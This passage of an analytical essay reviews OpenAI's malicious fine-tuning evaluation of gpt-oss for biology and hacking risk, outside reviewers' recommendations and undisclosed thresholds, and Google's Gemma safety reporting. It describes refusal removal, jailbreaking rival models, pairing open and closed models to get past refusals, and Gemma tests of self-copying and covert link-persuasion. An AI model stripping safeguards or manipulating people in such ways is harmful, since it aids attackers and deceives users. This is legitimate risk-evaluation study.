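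On Tacit Knowledge, the model scored about four points below the expert group's consensus but well above the 63% that a strong individual expert scored. On Gryphon Free Response, it scored more than three times the expert estimate, although a written plan can score well and still fail in a laboratory.

The researchers also had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer. This did not raise scores on the Tacit Knowledge questions, so an attacker probably couldn't improve the model's answers much this way.

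### Comparing gpt-oss with o3 and with open rivals

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 to assess absolute risk. If even a maliciously trained gpt-oss is weaker than o3, which OpenAI rated below High, then gpt-oss should be below High too, provided that rating was right. The researchers removed o3's refusals and gave it browsing. Their text puts the retrained gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but their chart shows o3 ahead by about one point, and the model card also ranks o3 first. A difference that small means nothing either way, so the 11-point gap on ProtocolQA is much more informative.

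OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from China to judge marginal risk, which it gave more weight than in earlier releases. When one of the Chinese models refused to answer, OpenAI used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get an answer.

The retrained gpt-oss was the strongest open model overall, but not by much. Kimi K2 was almost level with it on Tacit Knowledge, and all three rivals were within the margin of error on Gryphon Free Response. On ProtocolQA, the retrained gpt-oss was slightly ahead of DeepSeek. The clear exception was TroubleshootingBench, the test on which memorised answers are least likely to help. Even before the retraining, gpt-oss beat every rival on it by a statistically significant margin.

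OpenAI was somewhat lucky with its timing. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during testing. Without Kimi K2, the retrained gpt-oss would have led the best other open model on Tacit Knowledge by seven points instead of one.

In the 2025 paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability but doesn't substantially advance what open models can do. They wrote in the abstract that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The abstract of the conference version, which has the same title, ends instead with their belief that the net new harm from the release is limited.

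### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology. SecureBio has four automated tests of its own. According to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, three of them are not public, so the answers are less likely to be in models' training data.

| Test | What it measures | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Solving problems in virology experiments | 101 text-only multiple-choice questions |
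| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Knowledge needed to work with a chosen set of pathogens | Multiple-response questions |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Knowledge of basic molecular biology methods | 200 multiple-response questions |
| World Class Biology (WCB) | Expertise that only a few specialists have | 70 open questions with marking schemes |

Averaged across the four tests, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The DeepSeek comparison is uncertain because the researchers estimated the effect of browsing from Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that seems to run on a version of DeepSeek R1, and they couldn't know exactly how Perplexity had modified the model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

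Besides quiz-style tests, SecureBio gave the model long biological design tasks, tested it as an agent, and manually tried to draw out dangerous help. Overall, it found that the retrained gpt-oss was generally above DeepSeek R1-0528 but below o3 in reliability and depth.

The virology results are more worrying than the ProtocolQA results. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the VCT, while o3 scores 43.8%. OpenAI ran an earlier version of the test itself, and every model in the comparison beat the human average of 40%. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Epoch AI argues that the VCT is substantially more informative about real danger than LAB-Bench, the collection that ProtocolQA comes from. If so, gpt-oss looked weakest on one of the less informative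 tests. But gpt-oss can't read images, which is a real handicap in a laboratory because it can't work out from a photograph why an experiment failed.

### Did reducing the biology data make a difference?

Before this testing, OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering hazardous material out of the training text and cutting several biology datasets to about half their usual share. To find out whether reducing the biology data had any effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without the reduction.

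gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini are about equally good at general tasks. On GPQA, for instance, they scored 80.1% and 81.4%. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have been noticeably worse at biology. The researchers removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training mixture they had used for gpt-oss, then gave both models biology tests. gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, so the cut seems to have made little difference.

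Wallace and colleagues suggest that if removing half the data didn't hurt the model, an attacker may not gain much by restoring it. But the comparison mainly concerns the halved datasets, not the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out, and the researchers accept that restoring those documents might make the model more dangerous. The two models also differ in other ways that could hide an effect. A cleaner experiment would train gpt-oss twice, once with the full data and once without, but this would be very expensive.

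OpenAI's comparison provides no evidence that training gpt-oss on less biology data made it less capable, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes that data filtering will make open models safe.

### Training for hacking

For the hacking version, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak program, website or code to find a hidden piece of text. These challenges came from high school, university and ungraded sets. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training.

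The model worked in a Linux terminal with common security tools and a web browser. Because people post solutions to these challenges online, the researchers had o3 list the sites that carried solutions and blocked those sites. They also blocked any page that contained the hidden text or, in most cases, the challenge's name, and they saw no cheating.

The training had little effect. The hacking version scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reported that it scored three points below o3. To calculate the scores, OpenAI gave each model 16 attempts at every challenge and estimated its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

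The researchers also tried five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out several steps in sequence. In the hardest, the model had to break into an online shop and move between its machines. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success with hints, but OpenAI reports in the model card that none solved a single scenario. The researchers had no human baseline, but they expect that a professional could solve all five. The zeros are good evidence that gpt-oss couldn't carry out a whole attack alone in 2025. They can't show whether the malicious training brought it any closer, because a model that almost succeeds gets the same score as one that makes no progress.

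Training helped little in the hacking tests, partly because removing refusals and adding a browser, which had produced most of the gain in biology, didn't help there. The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, making errors with its tools, ignoring hints and giving up on promising ideas too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, and a few hundred more puzzles did not fix the failures.

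Later results from OpenAI's closed models fit that explanation. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. A better model can apparently eliminate a weakness in general skills within months, even if fine-tuning the old one barely helps.

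The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal model and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of the methods they tried added more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

### Trying 367 times

An attacker could also just keep trying. To estimate how far this would get them, the researchers fitted a curve to their results:

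pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is its chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much new attempts differ from earlier ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less. For example, a model with a 10% chance of success on its first attempt would need 14 attempts to reach 75% if α is 1, but 174 if α is 0.5.

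For the professional challenges, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. They describe the method as naive, and it assumes that the curve keeps its shape. How much protection this provides depends on the target. Someone breaking into a hospital's live network would probably set off an alarm long before the 367th attempt, but someone searching for flaws in open-source code on their own computer can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

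### Why OpenAI did not do this for AI research

OpenAI did not make a malicious version of gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third category it tracks. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold in that category, and that a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change this because OpenAI had already trained the model on many software and research tasks.

Instead, OpenAI tested the released model and a version without refusals on several sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4%, compared with 69.1% for o3. On a set of code changes made by OpenAI staff, the gpt-oss models were two points behind o4-mini. OpenAI also had models reproduce ten AI research papers from scratch, and o3 and o4-mini did best. Skipping the malicious version seems reasonable, because anyone who could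 train gpt-oss to match a strong mid-career research engineer, the standard for High capability here, would probably have the skills to build a good model of their own.

### What the tests could have missed

The researchers acknowledge that their tests fell short of the "worst-case" in the paper's title. Their training sets were small and patchy, with plenty of cryptography puzzles, for instance, but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, usually a single model with a browser or a terminal. Other researchers have got better results by splitting work among several models or by adding specialist software. Reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses knowledge it already has, so an attacker who trained gpt-oss on new facts might get further.

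All of these limits make gpt-oss look safer than it is. But few attackers have anything like OpenAI's training system, private biology data or staff. It is hard to say whether the limits or OpenAI's advantages matter more. OpenAI's team was probably ahead of almost any attacker in 2025, but attackers can keep working on the same weights for years with improving tools.

The scores are also noisy, so many of the small differences between models could easily be due to chance. Removing refusals lowered the model's ProtocolQA score by four points, although OpenAI had checked that the model never refused those questions. That drop was larger than the gain from all the biology training on the same test.

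The comparison with open rivals probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds, because an attacker could make those rivals stronger than they were when tested. The researchers did no malicious fine-tuning on DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen, and gave them no browsing in OpenAI's own tests, because they lacked the resources to repeat the whole process for every model. Even without that tuning, Kimi K2 roughly matched the retrained gpt-oss on Tacit Knowledge, which is fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss adds little there.

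Test scores also leave out practical differences that might matter to an attacker, such as how much a model costs to run, how easy it is to fine-tune and how often it makes things up. gpt-oss is cheap to run for its ability, which would help an attacker, but its tendency to make things up would be a hindrance. Wallace and colleagues still judged the marginal risk to be small, but warned that a series of small advances by different developers could eventually bring open models to High.

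## Did the tests show that gpt-oss was below the threshold?

OpenAI's tests make it likely that gpt-oss was below High capability in August 2025, but they are not conclusive for biology. The evidence is strong for cybersecurity, because even OpenAI's best released models were well short of High. For biology, it depends on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had put only just below High, and on gpt-oss being bad at fixing laboratory protocols. OpenAI also did not disclose what scores would have led it to call gpt-oss High, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. There is much stronger evidence that gpt-oss was only slightly more capable than other open models.

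### The argument from o3

OpenAI's main argument about absolute capability can be written in three lines:

1. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b is no more capable than o3 in biology or hacking.
2. o3 is below High capability in both fields.
3. Therefore gpt-oss-120b is below High capability in both fields.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests by Wallace and colleagues and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold. That conclusion follows if the tests measure the abilities that matter for High, and if OpenAI got about as much capability out of gpt-oss as an attacker could. Wallace and colleagues don't claim that their paper settles the question.

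Comparing two models has an advantage over comparing one model with a fixed score, because the ranking may still be right even if the test is too easy and both models do well. But any mistake OpenAI made about o3 carries over to its assessment of gpt-oss.

In its model card, OpenAI also gives a more direct reason for its verdict in biology. The retrained model did well on written biology questions, but it did not meet the indicative thresholds on complex protocol debugging, and it can't read images. An attacker might get around the lack of image input by having another model describe a photograph. The weakness in protocol debugging is harder to get around, so the verdict depends heavily on it.

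### Was gpt-oss weaker than o3?

The tests mostly showed that gpt-oss was below the threshold. The retrained gpt-oss was well behind o3 on ProtocolQA and about level with it on Tacit Knowledge and SecureBio's tests. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extra biology training, but had only removed o3's refusals and let it browse. With the same training, o3 would probably have scored higher, so the comparison, if anything, favored gpt-oss.

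OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, published in April 2025, reported that o3 without refusals and with browsing scored 43% on ProtocolQA. It was the only model tested that beat the median expert score of 42%. By July, OpenAI had done further work to stop models finding the answers online and had lowered o3's score by a few points, which put it below the median expert.

### Was o3 below High?

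There is little doubt that gpt-oss was below the threshold in cybersecurity. Before o3's release, the security company Pattern Labs tested it for OpenAI. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In OpenAI's own simulation of an online shop's network, o3 succeeded only when OpenAI gave it part of the solution code. Wallace and colleagues point out that a bad score on tests like these is strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to be High, although a good score wouldn't prove that it was.

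In biology, o3 was closer to the High threshold. The Safety Advisory Group put it below High, but OpenAI wrote in the same document that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It expected models to cross the threshold soon. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

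METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought a model's ProtocolQA score might determine whether it counted as High, since o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests. o3 scored below the experts on ProtocolQA and also on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later.

Even METR's count of three depends on the choice of baseline. On Tacit Knowledge, o3 beat the 63% scored by a strong individual expert but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus. If the consensus score is the baseline, o3 beat the experts on only two of the four tests.

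### The product that OpenAI did treat as High

On 17 July 2025, nineteen days before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* safety report, the company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But the product was a small improvement on models that were already close to the High threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several improvements might each look minor and together reach it.

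On OpenAI's standard biology tests, ChatGPT agent fell on the same side of every expert or human baseline as o3 and the retrained gpt-oss.

| Test and baseline | o3 | ChatGPT agent | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response, about 20% | Above | Above | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting, 40% | Above | Above | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge, strong individual expert, 63% | Above | Above | Above |
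| Tacit Knowledge, expert consensus, 80% | Below | Below | Below |
| ProtocolQA, median expert, 42% | Below, after correction | Below | Below |
| ProtocolQA, main expert baseline, 54% | Below | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% | Below | Not reported | Below |
| **OpenAI's verdict in biology** | Below High | Treated as High | Below High |

No one could have predicted OpenAI's verdicts from these results alone. OpenAI can apparently treat a model as High even if it fails ProtocolQA, which weakens the most direct reason for thinking that gpt-oss was below the High threshold.

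OpenAI had other evidence about ChatGPT agent. SecureBio gave it ten very specialised questions that depended on searching the scientific literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio also found it better than o3 at picking out the most effective ways to cause harm with little effort. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10.

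OpenAI's three verdicts are consistent if ChatGPT agent was better than o3 and o3 was at least as good as gpt-oss. But OpenAI drew the line between o3 and ChatGPT agent as a precaution, and a slightly more cautious company might have put o3 above it too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI also reports no panel like the seven experts, although SecureBio tested the retrained model by hand.

Caution also required OpenAI to give up much less with ChatGPT agent. It could add safeguards and launch the product anyway, whereas treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not publishing it. OpenAI can fairly reply that gpt-oss was no improvement on o3, so there was no advance to be cautious about. Still, one would expect a company to be at least as careful with a release it can't take back.

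### What METR reviewed

In October 2025, METR published its review of OpenAI's methods. METR did not test gpt-oss itself or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights, and it describes the scope as intentionally narrow. OpenAI's guidelines allowed recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would help draw out dangerous capabilities or add tests, and could be completed within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. This presumably ruled out anything slow, such as a laboratory study with novices.

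OpenAI showed the reviewers an early draft of the malicious fine-tuning paper, details of the training data, and test transcripts, then gave them an hour to question the researchers. The results in the draft and the transcripts came from a retrained version of o4-mini, not gpt-oss. Holding the review at this stage made sense if the aim was to improve the experiment, since OpenAI could still change its methods before the final runs on gpt-oss, but METR had to give its advice before it could see the gpt-oss results.

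METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

- check that ProtocolQA was reliable;
- train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA;
- show how scores changed as the model got more attempts or computing time;
- spell out the money, skills and data that attackers with few resources would have;
- separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability;
- state clear criteria for High capability, and justify both the criteria and the use of ProtocolQA.

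According to METR, OpenAI carried out all of these except the clear criteria, which it carried out in part. OpenAI fixed a version of ProtocolQA that had been overestimating performance, reran every model, and built the training set of faulty protocols.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counts eight as implemented and one as partly implemented. OpenAI was more willing to train the model harder than to run more tests on it. METR counts five of its seven suggestions about elicitation as implemented, but only two of its six about additional evaluations.

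METR also points out a gap in the threat model it was asked to consider. A biology start-up with a large budget could retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own research and publish the new weights. A novice could then download that model without needing the start-up's money or skill. METR did not assess what such retraining might produce because it was outside the threat model.

### The thresholds that OpenAI kept to itself

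METR asked, for example, which expert baselines a model would have to beat before OpenAI called it High. OpenAI answered that it made such decisions through a holistic process, and that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other tests could not measure. When METR asked again after the paper came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology. It did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

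Pre-registering a threshold means writing it down before seeing the results, which stops a company from setting it just above whatever its model scored. But nobody outside OpenAI has seen its thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether it kept to them. METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It accepts that this is awkward when a developer adds new tests, and suggests as a compromise that developers share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each assessment.

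OpenAI has disclosed only one threshold. In the model card, it uses the 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. The other thresholds may also be expert baselines, but that wouldn't explain how many of them a model has to pass, or why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High given its results.

There may be good reasons for some secrecy. If a threshold were published, a developer could be tempted to train a model to score just under it, and attackers might learn from detailed criteria which skills matter most. But OpenAI could still have shown METR the thresholds in confidence, since METR had already signed a nondisclosure agreement.

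That agreement also gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the process did not change its conclusions. It made one material edit, removing a mention of differences between the early draft of the paper and the published version, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked for the change. The mention had been part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. Without it, readers can't tell whether the draft was any clearer about the criteria than the published paper. OpenAI's request might be routine confidentiality, but the removed passage concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met.

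### The advice that OpenAI rejected

The three outside reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations in all and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's, which were 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. That leaves five recommendations for the other two reviewers, too few to include the remaining six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations.

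OpenAI published the three urgent recommendations it rejected, together with its reasons, which is unusually open.

One reviewer suggested having the model attempt each task several times in every test and keeping the best attempt. OpenAI had tried something similar in parts of its testing and expected little further gain. That expectation seems fair for the hacking tests, where such methods had barely helped.

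Another suggestion was to leave ProtocolQA out of the thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a unique safety signal and that dropping it would leave a major gap. Both sides have a point. ProtocolQA tests something a novice would need, but it was one of the few tests on which gpt-oss fell clearly short of the experts. Without it, the case that the model was below High would have rested much more heavily on TroubleshootingBench, which has only 52 protocols.

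OpenAI also says it implemented the recommendation to set clear criteria, by clarifying them and keeping ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. It's unclear whether "required" means that OpenAI must run the test or that a model must pass it to be classified as High. The case of ChatGPT agent suggests the former.

The reviewer's third suggestion was that OpenAI estimate how well an attacker could do with two models, asking a strong closed model most questions and turning to gpt-oss only when the closed model refused. OpenAI declined because its closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless, so gpt-oss would rarely be needed. This is a good reason not to run the calculation on those questions, but it also means that OpenAI's tests couldn't measure one of the more plausible ways to misuse gpt-oss.

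### How likely is it that gpt-oss was really High?

Soon after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect fit OpenAI's definition of High in biology, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. Greenblatt's guess for o3 was 35%.

Most of his doubt about gpt-oss seems to come from his doubt about o3. If gpt-oss can be High only when o3 is too, his figures imply a 71% chance (25 divided by 35) that gpt-oss is High if o3 is. On these numbers, learning that gpt-oss is slightly weaker than o3 is only mildly reassuring. Knowing whether OpenAI was right about o3 would be much more useful.

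Greenblatt was reasonably happy with the quality of the evaluations and with OpenAI's choice of reviewers, but he did not accept that the tests ruled out High. He described OpenAI's effort to draw out the model's biology skills as low to moderate. He estimated that the release would kill perhaps 2,000 people in expectation through bioterrorism. This is an average over possible outcomes, so a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that killed two million people would give the same figure.

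He still tentatively supported the release because he expected it to prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run, partly by helping safety researchers who need good open models to study. The deaths it might cause made him reluctant to endorse it strongly. His figures are one person's judgment, and someone who thought bioterrorists were much rarer or less competent would get a far lower number. But they show how someone can think a model may well be above a danger threshold and still want it published, even though conditional openness is supposed to prevent such releases.

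Others thought Greenblatt had overrated the model. One critic argued that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss for standard benchmarks and that the model did worse than o4-mini and several Chinese models on less familiar tests. The critic also argued that it made things up so often that it posed almost no risk. Another user found it too unreliable to be useful and expected it to be hard to fine-tune. Greenblatt, who had relied on the published scores, agreed that the model might be much less capable than it looked.

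The point about unreliability seems right to me for novices, who can't easily tell which step in a set of instructions is wrong. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent found that its mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. gpt-oss is probably even less reliable, although browsing helps. The claim about fine-tuning is less convincing, because OpenAI removed the refusals without lowering the model's general scores, though it used a training system that few attackers could match.

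Growing a dangerous organism takes physical skills that are hard to write down, such as holding a pipette without contaminating a sample, and written tests capture only some of them. A model could therefore outscore experts on those tests and be of little use to a novice in the lab, or it could fail ProtocolQA and still help a novice with the steps they were stuck on.

### Credit for the testing, and doubts about the release

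Most of the experts whose reactions Mowshowitz collected gave OpenAI credit for its methods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and reporting which advice it had rejected, though he didn't always follow its reasoning. He added that OpenAI had once promised testing this rigorous for all its frontier models, but had broken the promise and then quietly removed it. David Manheim, who opposes publishing the weights of frontier models, said OpenAI had acted "as responsibly as possible", but called that a very low bar. He thought the model was unlikely to be much more useful than others already available without monitoring, and that those could already enable bioterrorism.

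Mowshowitz approved of using both an absolute and a relative limit, and of applying them to the maliciously trained model, provided that a different result would really have stopped the release. He was less sure about the results. He thought that one of OpenAI's comparisons with other open models showed a potentially substantial jump, and that gpt-oss might matter more than its scores suggest because it is smaller and cheaper to run. He concluded that the release was a huge mistake, but mainly because he expected Chinese companies to learn from the model. That concern has little to do with whether the model was High.

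### Capability and danger

Supporters and critics of the release mostly agree on how capable gpt-oss was relative to other models. It was at best slightly ahead of the leading open models in biology, and probably a little behind o3. Even Greenblatt, a sceptic, thought the evidence for the comparison with open models was strong.

The best evidence that gpt-oss's absolute capability was below High is its poor performance on two protocol tests, one of which used protocols that had never been online. Its frequent errors also support that conclusion. These are good reasons to think OpenAI's verdict was probably right, though they would be stronger if OpenAI had said beforehand that failing those two tests was enough to place a model below High.

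Comparing gpt-oss with a closed model raises another difficulty. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends setting danger thresholds at a lower level of released capability for open models than for closed ones, partly because skilled people can add to what the developer published. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning largely deals with that concern, since OpenAI measured the model after making such additions. The other reason is that more people can use and modify an open model, in settings that nobody controls, and OpenAI's fine-tuning can't account for that.

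o3 illustrates the difference. Although OpenAI had found it to be below High, so that the framework required no extra safeguards, OpenAI deployed what it called significant mitigations in the same areas of risk anyway. People who used o3 got its abilities with those protections around them. Someone who retrains gpt-oss to nearly the same level can use it on a private machine with no protections at all. The retrained model could be slightly less capable than o3 and still be the more dangerous of the two.

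## What has Google shown about the dangers of Gemma?

Google has published less about Gemma's dangerous abilities with each generation, even though the models have become much more capable. For Gemma 2, it gave detailed hacking scores and called the models' knowledge of CBRN hazards low. For Gemma 3, it again called CBRN knowledge low but gave no hacking scores. For Gemma 4, neither the model card nor the technical report gives results for hacking or CBRN knowledge. Gemma 4 may well be below all of Google's danger thresholds, but the best evidence for this comes from tests of other models.

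### Gemma 2 and the hacking scores

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) contains the most detailed evidence, which is also the oldest. Google tested the largest Gemma 2 model, which has 27 billion parameters, on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. A year later, it tested a closed model, Deep Think, on what appear to be the same sets. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the easy challenges as suited to a college student, the medium ones to a graduate student, and the hard ones to an experienced security professional.

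| Challenges solved | Easy (76) | Medium (13) | Hard (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 73 | 13 | 3 |

Gemma 2 solved a few more of the easy challenges than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier flagship, but far fewer than Gemini 1.5 Pro. It solved only one of the 26 harder ones. Deep Think had 10 or 20 attempts at each challenge, and Google doesn't give the number for the older models, so the last row may not be strictly comparable. Even so, these scores are good evidence that Gemma 2, as released, had little hacking ability.

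Google DeepMind also tested whether Gemma 2 could copy itself to other machines and acquire the resources to keep running. The model completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps but none of the ten full tasks, not even the easiest, which was to install a Bitcoin wallet. It did little better than guessing on three of four tests of spotting flaws in code.

Gemma 2 did better at persuasion. In role-played conversations with 100 people, 80% said they felt a personal connection with Gemma 2, compared with 82% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In another test, each model secretly tried to get people to click a suspicious link. Gemma 2 succeeded with 34% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 36%. A smaller model can therefore be much weaker than a larger one at hacking but about as good at persuading people.

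For CBRN, Google used its own multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a set developed by outside researchers about chemical hazards. It concluded that the models' knowledge was "low", but didn't publish any scores, the number of questions or the score it would have considered high. Google may reasonably have wanted to keep the questions secret, but an overall percentage would be of very little use to an attacker.

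### What a multiple-choice test can show

Google DeepMind writes in the Deep Think model card that the questions in these tests cover knowledge that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. A low score therefore suggests that a model is less likely to be dangerous. It is more informative than a high score, because a model that can answer the questions may still be harmless.

But a reader needs to know how low. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets about 25% right. A company could describe a score of either 30% or 50% as low, though a model that scores 30% has shown almost no knowledge and one that scores 50% knows a fair amount.

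The reassurance is also weaker for an open model, because people can add the knowledge it lacks by letting it browse the web or fine-tuning it on specialist texts. And choosing the right answer from a list is easier than working out a procedure from scratch.

Google tested Deep Think much more extensively. Specialists judged its written answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Then 15 experts, seven of them from outside the company, explored attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much its help would improve the chances of an attacker with few resources, and how much time it would save them. They thought it was substantially more helpful than web searches for some parts of an attack.

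Google DeepMind says it concluded that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold, the warning level just below the CCL, mainly because of this exercise and the model's general capabilities. Google describes no comparable exercise in its technical reports on Gemma 2, 3 or 4. If one of those models had posed a similar danger, multiple-choice questions alone might not have revealed it.

### Gemma 3 and the lighter set of tests

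Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 after a set of evaluations that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls "streamlined". The models rarely broke Google's content policies. Google also repeated the CBRN knowledge questions because Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than Gemma 2. Google again reported only that the models' knowledge was low. The report's safety section has no results for hacking, self-copying or persuasion.

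Google says that thorough testing of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about a less capable one, and that it reserves in-depth tests for models that may pose a heightened risk. This was quite a good argument at the time. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 42.4% on the science test GPQA Diamond, while Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 64.7%. If Google had tested a model that far ahead and found it safe, it had little reason to repeat every test on Gemma.

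In the same passage, however, Google DeepMind recognises that releasing weights is irreversible and therefore needs rigorous risk assessment. It also says that it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing". A company with many models to test is understandably concerned about speed, but speed is a weaker reason to test less when the company can't withdraw the model.

### Gemma 4 and the missing results

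The case for testing CBRN knowledge was much stronger for Gemma 4 than for Gemma 3. Google had repeated the CBRN questions for Gemma 3 because the model had improved at science. The largest Gemma 3 model scored about eight points higher on GPQA Diamond than the largest Gemma 2 model, while the gain from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was 42 points. Gemma 4 also improved at command-line work, which is useful for both programming and hacking. Gemma 4 31B scored 36% on a difficult set of command-line tasks, compared with 4% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

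Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* came out in July 2026, about three months after the first models. It contains many scores for mathematics, coding, vision and speech, but none for CBRN knowledge or hacking. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, has no scores for CBRN knowledge or hacking either. Both documents describe tests against content policies on child sexual abuse, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Google reports "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models and "minimal" violations, but gives no violation rates.

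These tests mainly measure how a model behaves when someone asks for something it shouldn't provide. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but refuses to explain would pass. The released gpt-oss looked harmless on OpenAI's questions about biological weapons for the same reason. Google DeepMind turned off its separate safety filters for the tests, but that doesn't remove the refusals a model has learned.

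Google also publishes a pre-trained version of Gemma 4, which has not had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. An attacker could start from that version, although it would be less convenient to use.

Google says Gemma 4 undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini, which could mean all of Gemini's dangerous-capability tests or only the content-policy tests. Google DeepMind published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under its Frontier Safety Framework, covering CBRN and cyber risks. If Gemma 4 went through all of those tests, Google has the results but did not publish them. If the statement refers only to the content-policy tests, it provides no evidence about dangerous capabilities.

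Google DeepMind adds that its testing upheld the commitments in the Frontier Safety Framework. That doesn't settle the question either, because the framework allows a lighter check for models that aren't at the frontier. The technical report mentions no separate framework report on Gemma 4 and doesn't name any danger level that Google found the models to be below. OpenAI published a below-threshold assessment of gpt-oss, whereas readers of these two documents have to infer that Google made one for Gemma 4.

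Google also doesn't report any malicious fine-tuning in the safety sections of its technical reports on the three generations, or in the Gemma 4 model card. It may have done some privately. But the published results describe models that nobody had tried to make dangerous, and an attacker could fine-tune the models for that purpose.

### Gemma 4 beside Gemini 2.5

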